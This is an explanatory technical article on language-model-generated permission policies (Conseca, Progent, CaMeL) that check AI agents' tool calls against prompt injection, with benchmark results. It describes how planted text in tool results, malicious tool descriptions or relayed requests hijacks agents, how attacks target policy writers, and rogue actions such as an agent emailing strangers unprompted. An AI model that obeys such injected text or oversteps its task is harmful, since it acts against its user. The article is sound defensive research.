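# Language models that write and enforce permission policies for AI agents' tool calls

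## Injected instructions and permissions fitted to a task

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools, which are software functions such as reading an inbox or making a bank transfer. General-purpose assistants such as the commercial Gemini Spark and the open-source OpenClaw give one agent a broad set of tools and accept almost any request in plain language. This breadth creates a security problem because the agent reads text written by strangers, who can put instructions in it. In one defence, which researchers developed mainly in 2025 and 2026, a separate language model call turns the user's request into a policy for that task, stating which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. A checker then compares every tool call with the policy before the call runs.

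### The agent loop and where planted text enters it

Suppose a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week, an example that comes from Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*. The agent has three tools. `list_transactions` returns the history of the account, `send_money` takes a recipient and an amount, and `send_email` sends a message. An ordinary program around the model, the harness, then runs a loop:

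1. The harness gives the model the user's request, the descriptions of the tools and the record of what has happened so far.
2. The model proposes a tool call, here `list_transactions`. At this point the call is only text, and nothing has happened to the account.
3. The harness runs the call.
4. The harness adds the result, a list of transactions, to the model's context (the text that the model reads before it produces its next output).
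5. The model reads the longer context and proposes the next call, here `send_money` with a name and an amount from the list, or it declares the task complete.

Planted text enters at step 4. For example, one entry in the transaction history might contain a note from a third party asking for money to be sent to a different account. The model reads this note in the same context as the user's request. If it acts on the note, it next proposes a `send_money` call with the wrong recipient, and that call looks like any other to the harness. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in data that the agent reads so that the agent acts for that party. In direct prompt injection, the attacker's text is part of the prompt itself.

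According to *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), agents are vulnerable to injected instructions because language models work directly on text and have no formal way to separate instructions from data. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, sorts an agent's inputs by trust. It treats the developer's and the user's prompts as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and documents from a retrieval database and the training data as somewhere in between. An ordinary program would receive such inputs through separate interfaces, but an agent's model processes them all as a single sequence, with only textual markers between them.

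Agents also make wrong calls when nobody is attacking them. Tiffany and colleagues use the term "rogue actions" for any tool call that departs from what the user wanted, whatever the cause. They cite a browsing agent that failed to find a page, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. A check on the call itself can stop wrong calls whether or not an attack caused them, because it does not require finding out why the model proposed the call.

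### How often current models follow planted instructions

Developers now train models to resist prompt injection, and the best models have become much harder to hijack. Anthropic reports its own tests of Claude Opus 5 in the model's system card. In a general test of indirect injection, quoted in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), an attacker succeeded with a probability of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the card gives a success rate of zero on a separate set of 129 scenarios for browser agents.

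These rates are low, but still too high for an agent that can move money. An attacker can send the same text to thousands of people, and even a 2% success rate would produce victims. The rates also vary widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results for newer systems from a tracker run by the security firm Gray Swan. Success rates within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. Developers who build agents on weaker models cannot rely on the model's own resistance, and even the strongest model only makes a successful attack unlikely, while a bank would want a rule that prevents it.

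### Why a fixed policy fails

In computer security, the usual defense against a program that an attacker may take over is a reference monitor, which checks every action the program attempts against an explicit policy and allows or denies it. Operating systems use reference monitors to limit which system functions a program may invoke or which files it may open. In the agent loop, the monitor sits between steps 2 and 3, after the model has proposed a call and before the harness runs it. The monitor only works if the agent cannot reach its tools without going through it.

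The developer of a traditional program can write its policy once because the program's purpose is known in advance. A general-purpose assistant has no fixed purpose beyond doing what the user asks. A policy that forbids `send_money` blocks a refund the user has requested. If the policy allows `send_money`, the assistant can transfer money even when asked only to summarise the inbox, and instructions planted in an email could exploit that. Refining the fixed rule helps only a little. A cap on the amount still allows theft below the cap, and a list of approved recipients blocks refunds to anyone new. The developer could instead ask the user to confirm every transfer, but then the user has to do the checking that the monitor was meant to do.

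The fixed policy violates least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its present task needs, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Some conventional software already adjusts its permissions as it runs. Tiffany and colleagues compare their approach to a program that reads its command line, works out which privileges it needs, and gives up the rest before processing data from the network. For an agent, the user's request serves as the command line. The refund needs `list_transactions` and one use of `send_money`, while the inbox summary needs neither tool.

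Nobody can write such a policy by hand for every request, and because requests come in ordinary language, translating them into policies takes a language model. Tiffany and colleagues give two reasons for trusting a model to write the rules when the agent's model is too unreliable to trust with the tools. The model that writes the policy can work without seeing untrusted data, so planted text does not reach it. It also does a single translation, whereas the agent makes a long run of decisions in which errors can build up. The first reason is stronger, but it holds only as long as designers keep untrusted data away from the policy-writing model. The second depends on how well models translate requests, which has to be tested by experiment. Translation errors can make a policy loose enough to allow an attack or so strict that it blocks the user's task.

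A vague request limits even a model that translates requests into permission policies perfectly. If a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week, and two people did, the request does not determine which of them should receive the refund.

### Three design choices

The policy generator is the model call that writes the policy, and designers must first decide what it may read. Under the strictest rule, it sees only the user's request, the tool documentation and perhaps some trusted context, meaning information that the designers assume an attacker cannot alter. Conseca, an early system of this type, keeps untrusted data away from its generator. However, the generator may then lack facts it needs. For example, a request may mention "the person who sent me money last week" when only the transaction history contains the name. Progent, another system, can revise its rules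 after the agent has read tool results. Those results can supply the missing facts, but they can also contain instructions planted by an attacker.

Systems also differ in what a policy can express. The simplest form is a tool allowlist, which permits or forbids whole tools regardless of their arguments. If `send_money` is on the list, the agent can send any amount to any recipient. An argument constraint limits the values a permitted tool may receive, for example by fixing the recipient. It works well when the request states the value, but poorly when the agent has to look it up. More expressive policy languages let the rule for one call depend on earlier calls and their results.

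Tiffany and colleagues treat a policy as a test on trajectories, which are sequences of tool calls together with their results. Let A be the set of trajectories that accomplish the user's task appropriately, and P the set that the policy permits. The ideal policy has P = A. An attacker can exploit trajectories in P but outside A, while trajectories in A but outside P are legitimate ways of doing the task that the policy blocks. If the policy language is crude, the generator must accept many errors of one kind or the other. The less the generator is allowed to read, the more it needs a language that can refer to data that hasn't been fetched yet.

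The policy enforcer, which allows or denies each call, may be code or a model. Code applies the same rule every time, regardless of any wording in the data, but it cannot decide questions of meaning, such as whether an outgoing email faithfully summarizes a document. A model judge, which decides at run time whether a call or a value in it is acceptable, can attempt such questions. However, it often has to read text that an attacker may have written, which makes it vulnerable to injected instructions too. Debenedetti and colleagues scored their tests with code rather than a language model for a similar reason, arguing that an attack good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the evaluator. A system can also combine the two, using code to apply most of the policy and a model judge for a few narrow questions.

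### Measuring what a policy costs and what it stops

Experiments on these systems report three quantities. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The analytical defence rate, which Tiffany and colleagues use, is the share of attacker goals that the policy rules out even if the agent is fully hijacked. To calculate it, they assume that the agent will propose whatever calls the attacker wants and that every model judge will give the attacker's preferred answer, then look for any sequence of permitted calls that reaches the goal.

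Take an invented test with ten user tasks and five attacker goals. Pairing each task with each goal gives 50 attack cases.

| Measure | No policy | With a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 8 of 10 tasks (80%) | 7 of 10 tasks (70%) |
| Attack success rate | 5 of 50 cases (10%) | 1 of 50 cases (2%) |
| Analytical defence rate | 0 of 50 cases (0%) | 40 of 50 cases (80%) |

With the policy in place, one attack succeeds, but the policy fails to block ten of the 50. Nine of those ten failed only because the model did not carry out the planted instruction. A stronger attack or a weaker model could make some of the nine succeed without any change to the policy. The attack success rate therefore reflects both the policy and the model's own resistance, and it is a poor measure of the policy when the model is as resistant as Opus 5. The analytical rate measures the policy alone but describes a worst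 case, so an analytical defence rate of 80% does not mean that one attack in five succeeds in use. Utility needs its own column because a policy that denied every call would score perfectly on security.

Three benchmarks supply most of the tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo from 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. The first version combined these tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases. Code checks the final state of each environment to decide whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded. Later work on the same 97 tasks uses different numbers of attack instances, such as 949 in *Sapien*.

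*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of attacks. It tests 13 models using ten scenarios, 400 tasks and more than 400 tools, and reports an average success rate of 84.30% for the most effective attack. The attacker adds their own tools to the agent's toolkit and succeeds when the agent uses them, so a policy that allows only the tools a task needs should stop many of these attacks without any rule on arguments.

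Toolathlon, described in *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), has 108 long tasks across 32 applications. The tasks average about 27 tool-calling turns, and a script checks the outcome of each. The benchmark contains no attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote 212 attack instances aimed at the tools and data each task uses. An allowlist cannot remove those tools without breaking the task, so these attacks are a harder test for a policy than ASB's, which use tools foreign to the task.

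High scores on such tests can overstate how well a defence works. Wang and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the prompt specifies completely, which favours defences that simply keep the agent from acting on what it reads. Real requests often depend on what the agent reads, as the refund depends on a name in the transaction history. When they tested eight defences on such tasks, none combined trustworthiness, utility and speed. Some of those that police the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent, and others refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

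## Conseca, a policy written before the agent reads untrusted data

Conseca is a research framework that writes a new policy for every request and keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes it. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), two researchers at Google, proposed it in *Contextual Agent Security* as a first step towards permissions that fit the purpose of each action. They observe that few actions are harmful in themselves. Deleting emails, for example, is appropriate when the user wants to clear out junk but not when the user wants a summary. In the talk that accompanied the paper, they gave the example of a medical result, which a patient may want to send to a doctor but not to a manager. A fixed rule on `send_email` cannot distinguish between these cases.

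### From a request to a set of rules

Conseca adds two function calls to an existing agent. The first, `set_policy`, runs once when a request arrives. The second, `is_allowed`, runs before every tool call. Together they work as follows:

1. The policy generator receives the user's request and the trusted context. Its prompt also contains the tool documentation and a few example policies that show the model what a good answer looks like.
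2. For each tool, the generator returns a yes or no on whether the tool may run at all, a constraint on its arguments, and a written rationale.
3. The agent, which reads everything including untrusted text, proposes a tool call.
4. Ordinary code looks the tool up in the policy. If the tool may run, the code compares the arguments with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of permitted strings. For example, `/tmp/.*` matches any path inside the temporary directory.
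5. The harness runs a permitted call. After a denial it adds the rationale to the agent's context so that the agent can try something else, and after ten failures in a row the agent gives up.

The rationale is for human readers. A developer can ask the user to approve the policy before the agent starts, or log it for a later audit. The enforcer applies only the constraints, so someone has to check that the rationale matches them. Tsai and Bagdasarian leave that check to experts, "perhaps automated".

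Writing the policy takes a few seconds per request, depending on the model's size. The paper suggests storing policies for common requests to save time. Adding the email tool and some Linux file system commands took less than a day.

### Policies for urgent email and for a refund

The paper's main example is a request to fetch unread work emails and answer any that are urgent. The trusted context contains usernames and email addresses, and identifies the current user as Alice. In substance, the generator returned these rules:

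| Tool | May it run? | Constraint on arguments | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | Yes | The sender contains `alice`, the recipient contains `@work.com`, and the subject contains `urgent` | The task requires urgent replies, from Alice, to users on the work email list |
| `delete_email` | No | None | The task involves no deletion |

This policy would stop a hijacked agent from emptying the inbox or writing to an ordinary outside address. However, it has no rule on the body of an email, so the agent could send any text to any colleague as long as the subject included the word "urgent". The rationale for the recipient rule limits recipients to users on a list, but the rule's pattern accepts any address containing the company's domain. The subject rule can also block legitimate work, because a reply to an urgent message headed "Server down" fails unless the agent adds "urgent" to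 the subject.

The refund from the previous section is harder because the request does not name the recipient. Suppose the trusted context contains the date and the user's three saved payees, Ana Ruiz, Ben Okafor and Chloe Martin. An invented policy in Conseca's style could look like this:

| Tool | May it run? | Constraint on arguments | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_transactions` | Yes | None | The agent must find out who sent the money |
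| `send_money` | Yes | The recipient is one of the three saved payees, and the amount matches `^[0-9]{1,3}$` | A refund goes to a known person, and a large sum would be unusual |
| `send_email` | No | None | The task involves no email |

If an attacker plants an instruction in the transaction history to send money to an unknown account, the code denies the transfer. The agent can still pay the wrong payee, or pay up to 999 when it owed 40. It can also pay several times, because the enforcer checks each call independently of earlier ones. The limit on the amount is crude because regular expressions match text rather than compare quantities, so the simplest way to cap a number is to limit its digits. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that a later policy language could include comparisons such as "greater than".

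Like any list of approved recipients, this one also blocks a refund to somebody new. If the user had asked the agent to refund Ben Okafor 40 pounds, the generator could have fixed the recipient and the amount, and a hijacked agent could do no worse with `send_money` than repeat the correct payment. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes a later system that also writes its policy once and doesn't change it. One of its rules restricts sensitive banking arguments to values stated in the user's instruction, so it would allow the refund to Ben only if the request named him.

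### What isolation prevents and what it costs

A short piece of notation shows why an attacker cannot loosen a Conseca policy. Let *u* be the user's request, *d* the tool documentation and *c* the trusted context. The generator *G* produces the policy

π = *G*(*u*, *d*, *c*).

At step *t*, the agent's model reads the request and the history *h*ₜ, which contains every tool result so far, and proposes a call *a*ₜ. The enforcer *E* then computes *E*(*a*ₜ, π) and returns either "allow" or "deny". An attacker who controls part of *h*ₜ can change what the agent proposes, but the history is not an input to *G*, and *E* is ordinary code that does not follow instructions in text. The only calls that run are therefore those in the set {*a* : *E*(*a*, π) = allow}, which was fixed before the agent opened its first email.

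An attacker can still make the agent choose badly among the calls the policy allows. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that checking calls one at a time can miss harm that builds up across them, such as a flood of individually harmless emails. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) argue that a hijacked agent could predict what the policy allows and combine permitted calls into a harmful sequence. Conseca makes the policy easier to predict by giving the agent the reason for every denial.

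Villa and colleagues also object that a language model used to protect another is open to the same kind of attack. Isolating the policy generator from untrusted data prevents this as long as an attacker hasn't tampered with the trusted context. The generator can still make mistakes without any attacker, and a policy that is too permissive stays in force for the whole task.

The main drawback of isolation is that the generator cannot foresee actions that depend on unread data. The paper's example is a user who asks the agent to carry out the tasks requested in a manager's email. Before anyone opens the email, the right policy could involve booking a room, sending a file or deleting a folder. The generator must either permit many actions the email may not request or deny one that it does. Coding agents face the same difficulty. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) considers an agent that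 must run tests and fix whatever fails, where the next step depends on the failure log, and concludes that such tasks need plans and policies that can change along the way. Updating the policy from the log, however, would expose the generator to untrusted data, which isolation is meant to prevent.

Common benchmarks understate this drawback. According to *AgentDyn* (2026), only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan. Attacks also seem to succeed most often when requests are open-ended. *AutoDojo* (2026) compared defences on AgentDyn's tasks. In the shopping tasks, attack success never exceeded 15.3% when the request specified everything, but reached 77.8% when it left the action open. The GitHub tasks showed a similar gap, with 25.4% and 77.8%, but the daily-life tasks did not.

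Other systems isolate the planning instead of the policy. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a design in which a privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls, while a quarantined model without tools processes emails and web pages. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answers as variables, and the privileged model receives only the variables' names. Planted text therefore cannot add a tool call, but it can corrupt a value, such as the name of the person to refund. CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, addresses that weakness. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and policy functions check those tags before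 every tool call. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches run but cannot add new ones. Conseca's agent reads everything and can change its plan at any point, which makes Conseca easier to add to an existing agent but allows planted text to lead that agent to any call the policy permits. Conseca also generates a policy for each task, whereas CaMeL depends on people to write and maintain its security policies, a burden that worries Willison (2025) in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

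### Choosing the trusted context

Conseca relies on the developer to decide which information an attacker cannot alter. This decision is hard for email addresses, for example. If the generator can read the user's address list, it can limit the agent to one team's address instead of every address at the company. But an address can be long enough that a stranger could, in principle, put instructions to the generator in it. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that a developer might trust addresses from a domain the company monitors and leave out the rest.

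More context makes a tighter policy possible but does not guarantee one. In the urgent-email example, the generator had the addresses and still allowed the whole domain. In a similar case from the talk by Tsai and Bagdasarian, the user wants emails about urgent vulnerabilities forwarded to the engineer on call. The stated context does not identify that engineer, and the resulting rule permits forwarding to anyone at the company. A duty roster in the trusted context would have let the generator name one recipient.

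The prototype treats email addresses and categories, file and directory names, usernames, the time and the date as trusted context. File names are a questionable choice. One test task asks the agent to copy email attachments into the user's home directory, and the sender of an email normally chooses the names of its attachments. Once the files are saved, those names become part of the trusted context for the next request. The developer could rename attachments as they arrive, or give the generator only the names of directories that the user created.

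Conseca also treats the request itself as trusted, which is reasonable when the user types it. That trust is less justified when the user pastes in text from elsewhere, and it can fail when another agent supplies the request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with three CaMeL agents, one of which delegated work to the other two. The first agent correctly treated a database result as untrusted data, then included it in its instructions to another agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and added a step to its plan that sent private data out. On the paper's benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% when the agents passed untrusted values through a separate channel. A Conseca generator that takes its requests from another agent would need a similar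 separation.

### The prototype test

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on a Linux computer with ten user accounts, each with folders of files and a mailbox of work and personal email. They wrote 20 tasks that call for several tool calls and some judgement, such as backing up important files by email or reporting crashed processes. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini also wrote the policies. They ran each task five times under each of four conditions: no policy, a permissive fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, a restrictive fixed policy that blocked every action that would change anything, and Conseca.

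| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Completed runs, out of 100 | Denied inappropriate forwarding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 70 | No |
| Permissive | 12.2 | 61 | No |
| Restrictive | 0.0 | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | 60 | Yes |

The agent completed no tasks under the restrictive policy because every task involves writing or sending something. Conseca and the permissive policy differ by a single run, which is far too little to rank them. Most of the failures had nothing to do with policies. The agent failed six tasks even without restrictions, four of them because they needed more than 100 actions. One of these failed tasks was a version of the urgent-email task, so the paper's main example policy was never tested on a task the agent could complete.

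With Conseca, the agent failed two tasks that the unrestricted agent completed: taking notes from emails with a colleague and summarising important emails into a file. It also failed both under the permissive policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian explain that the two policies denied steps the tasks did not strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and that the agent then got stuck. This explanation makes sense for Conseca but is hard to reconcile with a permissive policy that blocks only deletion. The results also count removing duplicate files as completed under the permissive policy, although that task requires deletion. Either the rule against deletion was narrower than described or the scoring was lenient, so the permissive result is a weak basis for judging Conseca's utility.

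The security result comes from a single planted email, which asked the reader to forward a class of sensitive messages. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. Conseca's code denied the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to do whatever urgent emails requested. Sixteen of the 20 tasks involve sending email, so a tool allowlist would have had to permit `send_email` in those tasks. Only constraints on the arguments could block the forwarding there, which is a point in favour of Conseca's finer rules.

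In the paper, the forwarding address in this email belongs to the company, but Tsai and Bagdasarian described it in their talk as an unknown attacker's address. The paper's version is the harder test, because a rule that allows any company address would stop mail to an outsider but not to a colleague. One email is too few to estimate an attack success rate. Tsai and Bagdasarian did not vary the attack or report trying to find calls that their policies would wrongly permit, and they call the results preliminary.

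The agent also ran on an old model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google shut down on 29 September 2025, about four months after the workshop, according to its change log (Google, 2026). Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available in October 2026. A current model would probably complete some of the six tasks that defeated the original agent, and it might ignore the planted email without any policy. Isolating the generator and checking actions in code would work the same way with any model, but how tight the rules are depends on the model that writes them. The 2025 figures therefore show that the design can run real tasks and block an unwanted action, but they do not measure the security or utility of policies written by a current model.

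## Progent, per-tool rules that a model rewrites during the task

Progent, a framework from researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Barbara, lets a language model rewrite the policy as tool results arrive, because a policy written at the start cannot include details the agent has not yet read. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of tasks that need this. In one, a user asks a banking agent to pay Apple based on past transactions. The request does not contain Apple's account number, so the first policy permits transfers to anyone. Once the agent has looked up the number, the policy should permit transfers only to that account. In the other, an agent collecting colleagues' hobbies from Slack finds that one of them has posted a link to a blog. The first policy does not permit browsing because the request gave no sign that it would be needed, so the model has to add that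 permission before the agent can open the page.

### The form of a rule

A Progent policy is a list of rules, and each rule concerns one tool. In the 2025 version a rule has five parts:

- an effect, which is either "allow" or "forbid";
- the name of the tool;
- conditions on the tool's arguments, which must all hold for the rule to apply;
- a fallback, which is what happens in place of a blocked call;
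- a priority, which decides the order in which the enforcer tries the rules.

The conditions can compare numbers, look a value up in a list, measure the length of an array or match text against a regular expression, and these tests can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". A Progent rule can require an amount of at most 100, whereas a Conseca policy has to cap a payment by limiting its digits. The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return a message to the agent. The default message gives the reason for the denial and repeats the user's original request, which can help a distracted agent return to its task.

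Progent stores its rules in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing what structured data may contain. AI companies already use this format to describe tools to their models, so a model can write Progent rules without extra training. An existing software library can check calls against the rules.

### A refund, checked line by line

Take the user who wants to refund the person who sent them money last week. Suppose the agent has read the transaction history, which shows that Ben Okafor sent 40 pounds, and the model has updated the policy to match. An invented policy for this moment could contain three rules:

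| Rule | Author | Effect and tool | Condition | Priority | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The developer | Forbid `send_money` | The amount is above 500 | 2 | Ask the user |
| B | The model | Allow `list_transactions` | None | 1 | Return a message |
| C | The model | Allow `send_money` | The recipient is Ben Okafor and the amount is 40 | 1 | Return a message |

When the agent proposes a call, the enforcer, which is ordinary code, does the following:

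1. It selects the rules for the tool in question. For `send_money` these are A and C.
2. It sorts them by priority, highest first, and puts "forbid" before "allow" where priorities are equal. A comes first.
3. It inserts the call's actual arguments into each rule's conditions in turn, and the first rule whose conditions hold decides. An "allow" rule lets the call run unchanged, while a "forbid" rule replaces it with the fallback.
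4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call and returns the default message.

A payment of 40 to Ben meets both conditions of rule C but not the condition of rule A, so it runs. A payment of 40 to a stranger meets neither rule's conditions, so the enforcer blocks it at line 4. A payment of 900 to Ben triggers rule A, so the user has to decide whether it runs. If the agent tries to send an email, the enforcer finds no rules at line 1 and the call fails by default.

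Before the update, rule C had no conditions because the request named neither a recipient nor an amount. The developer's cap was then the only limit on `send_money`, and it applied only because it had higher priority. If the model's rule had come first, it would have allowed a payment of any size.

The enforcer considers each call on its own, as Conseca's does, so an agent could pay Ben 40 pounds several times under this policy.

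### Checks on the rules themselves

The 2025 version includes two ways to catch mistakes in the rules. One is a type checker, which compares each condition with the declared types of the tool's arguments. For example, if a tool declares `amount` as a number, a condition that treats it as a list is an error.

The other tool looks for overlapping rules. Two rules for the same tool overlap if some set of arguments meets the conditions of both. The order of the rules then decides the outcome. To find overlaps, Progent passes the combined conditions to Z3, an SMT solver, which checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. Before the update, rules A and C overlap because a payment of 900 satisfies both, and the developer can confirm that the prohibition should take precedence. After the update, they no longer overlap because no amount is both above 500 and equal to 40.

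Neither tool can determine whether a policy suits the task. For example, a rule that allows payments to an attacker's account can have correct types and overlap with no other rule.

### Three calls to the policy model

Developers can write Progent rules by hand, and Shi and colleagues expect them to do so for general prohibitions, such as a ban on deleting a hospital's patient database. For rules that depend on the task, Progent uses a language model in three separate calls:

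1. Before the agent starts, the model receives the tool definitions and the user's request. It removes the tools the request does not need and restricts the arguments of the others.
2. After a tool call, the model receives the tool definitions, the request and the call with its arguments, but not the result. It answers yes or no to whether the result could justify a change in permissions. For an email just sent or an irrelevant file, the answer should be no.
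3. If the answer is yes, the model receives the result and the current policy as well, and writes a new policy.

Because the second call doesn't see the tool's result, text planted in that result cannot trigger an update. The protection is incomplete because the agent chose the tool call's arguments, and an already hijacked agent may have copied an attacker's text into them. The second call also makes the third run less often, which saves time and limits how much untrusted text the policy writer reads.

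The third call has no such protection. In the notation of the previous section, Conseca's policy is *G*(*u*, *d*, *c*), where none of the inputs comes from the agent's reading. Progent's updated policy is

π′ = *G*(*u*, *d*, *a*, *r*, π),

where *a* is the latest tool call, *r* its result and π the current policy. An attacker who controls part of *r* can address the model that writes the permissions. The prompt for this call tells the model to take values only from "the benign content of the tool call result", which means the model must separate instructions from data, the very thing that agents do unreliably. The same prompt tells the model to allow every suitable value when it finds more than one. If three people sent the user money last week, a policy that follows this instruction may permit a payment to each of them.

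In some cases, a developer can avoid the third call by writing the update rule by hand. For example, if a lookup tool returns only account numbers from a trusted list, a fixed rule can add each number to the permitted recipients. This works because the source is trusted and its output has a fixed format. A transaction history meets neither condition because it contains notes written by strangers.

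### What updates gained in the 2025 tests

For the main 2025 experiments, Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, and they accepted its policies without human review. On AgentDojo, they added generic rules written by people. The percentages below are based on the benchmark's 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. The tool filter, an older defence, limits the agent to an allowlist of tools that a model picks for the task in advance.

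| Defence on AgentDojo | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 53.4% | 41.2% |
| Tool filter | 66.0% | 61.7% | 8.4% |
| Progent without updates | 70.1% | 57.2% | 3.8% |
| Progent with updates | 76.3% | 61.2% | 2.2% |

Most of the security came from the initial policy, which the model writes without reading any tool results. This policy cut successful attacks from 259 to 24, and updates reduced them further to 14. Updates improved utility more than security, with the agent completing six more of the 97 tasks.

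In banking tasks, where the agent often has to look up whom to pay, policy updates cut attack success from 9.7% to 2.8%, as one would expect if they narrowed the permitted recipients. In Slack tasks, the initial policy stopped every attack but was too strict, and the agent completed only 13 of 21 tasks. With updates it completed 19, but one attack in 105 succeeded. Whether updates are worth the risk also depends on which model writes the policy. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, updates raised attack success in banking from 2.1% to 31.9%.

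Shi and colleagues then tested planted text aimed at the update step. The most successful kind was designed to make the policy writer permit the attacker's calls, and it raised overall attack success from 2.2% to 4.0%. They call the increase small, which is true across the whole benchmark (11 extra cases), but in banking the rate rose from 2.8% to 12.5%, above the 9.7% with updates switched off. A developer of a banking agent who expected such attacks would therefore have been safer keeping GPT-4o's first policy unchanged. Text intended to prevent updates was less effective than an ordinary attack, succeeding in 1.3% of cases.

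On Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 7.3% without any human-written rules, while utility without attacks fell from 72.5% to 71.0%. Most of the remaining failures involved tools added by the attacker. The policy writer allowed them because their names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools and seemed relevant to the user's request. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could identify such tools without already knowing which ones to trust. When they used a list of trusted tools to write the rules by hand, attack success fell to zero. Such a list does not depend on the task, so a developer could write it once and let the model choose among the tools on it.

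### Malicious tool descriptions

The failures on Agent Security Bench point to a wider weakness in the design. All three model calls receive the tool definitions, including plain-language descriptions that the agent's developer may not have written. Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which outside servers supply both the tools and their descriptions. Whoever controls such a server can add text to the policy writer's input before the agent reads any email. Conseca's generator also reads tool documentation, so its isolation depends on that documentation being trustworthy.

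A malicious tool description can also lead an agent to misuse a different, legitimate tool, an attack studied in *Think Twice Before You Act* by a separate research group (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026). For instance, a weather tool's description could influence how the agent uses `send_money`, even if the agent never calls the weather tool. Removing the weather tool from the policy does not help if the policy writer has already acted on its description.

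The group tested this attack on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. They altered the descriptions of about 40% of the tools in each setting, choosing tools that the tasks rarely use, to try to make the agent send money, forward emails, post messages or book a hotel for the attacker. Against Progent, they also added text targeting its policy generator. Progent and the four other defences they tested made the attacks succeed less often, but success rates remained relatively high. Agents still completed most of their users' tasks, so a user might have noticed nothing wrong.

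An attacker who controls 40% of an agent's tools is in an unusually strong position, but one compromised server can supply many tools, and Progent's ban on silently trusting tool results does not cover tool descriptions. *Think Twice Before You Act* proposes a defence called Tool-Guard. When Tool-Guard finds a suspicious call, it divides the tools into two groups and asks the agent to plan with each group separately, so that a description in one group cannot affect the use of a tool in the other. It also checks each proposed call with model prompts that leave out the tool descriptions. Over five runs with GPT-4o, it kept average attack success to about 1.5%. A simpler precaution for Progent would be to give the policy writer only descriptions that the developer has reviewed, and to require another review whenever a server changes one.

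### Time and tokens

Each call to Progent's policy model adds time to a task, whereas ordinary code can check a tool call against a handful of rules in a tiny fraction of a second. A task that reads many sources may need a new policy after each one, so the delay grows with the number of tool calls that return new information.

*Think Twice Before You Act* reports how Progent affected task times on AgentDojo with the lighter model GPT-4o mini. Without attacks, Progent increased the average time from 3.97 to 5.66 seconds for banking tasks and from 11.68 to 11.91 seconds for travel tasks. Under attack, banking tasks took more than twice as long with Progent as without a defence, while travel tasks finished sooner.

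Progent's use of tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge, rose much more steeply. The total for all AgentDojo tasks without attacks nearly quadrupled, from 0.84 million to 3.07 million. Most of the added tokens are probably tool definitions, which each policy call repeats in full and which add little time because models process input far faster than they generate output. For short tasks on a fast model, the added charges may therefore be a greater concern than the delay.

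### The 2026 revision

Shi and colleagues have since revised the paper under the title *Progent: Securing AI Agents with Privilege Control*. The weak point of the first design was that the model read untrusted text when it updated the policy. The model still proposes the new policy, but the main change is that the solver now compares the new policy with the old one before the update takes effect.

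Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that a policy *P* permits. A proposed policy *P*′ is a narrowing if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that it permits nothing the old policy did not. Any other proposal is an expansion. Progent applies narrowings automatically and requires approval for expansions. As a result, the permitted set can only shrink between one approval and the next:

*A*(*P*₀) ⊇ *A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂) ⊇ …

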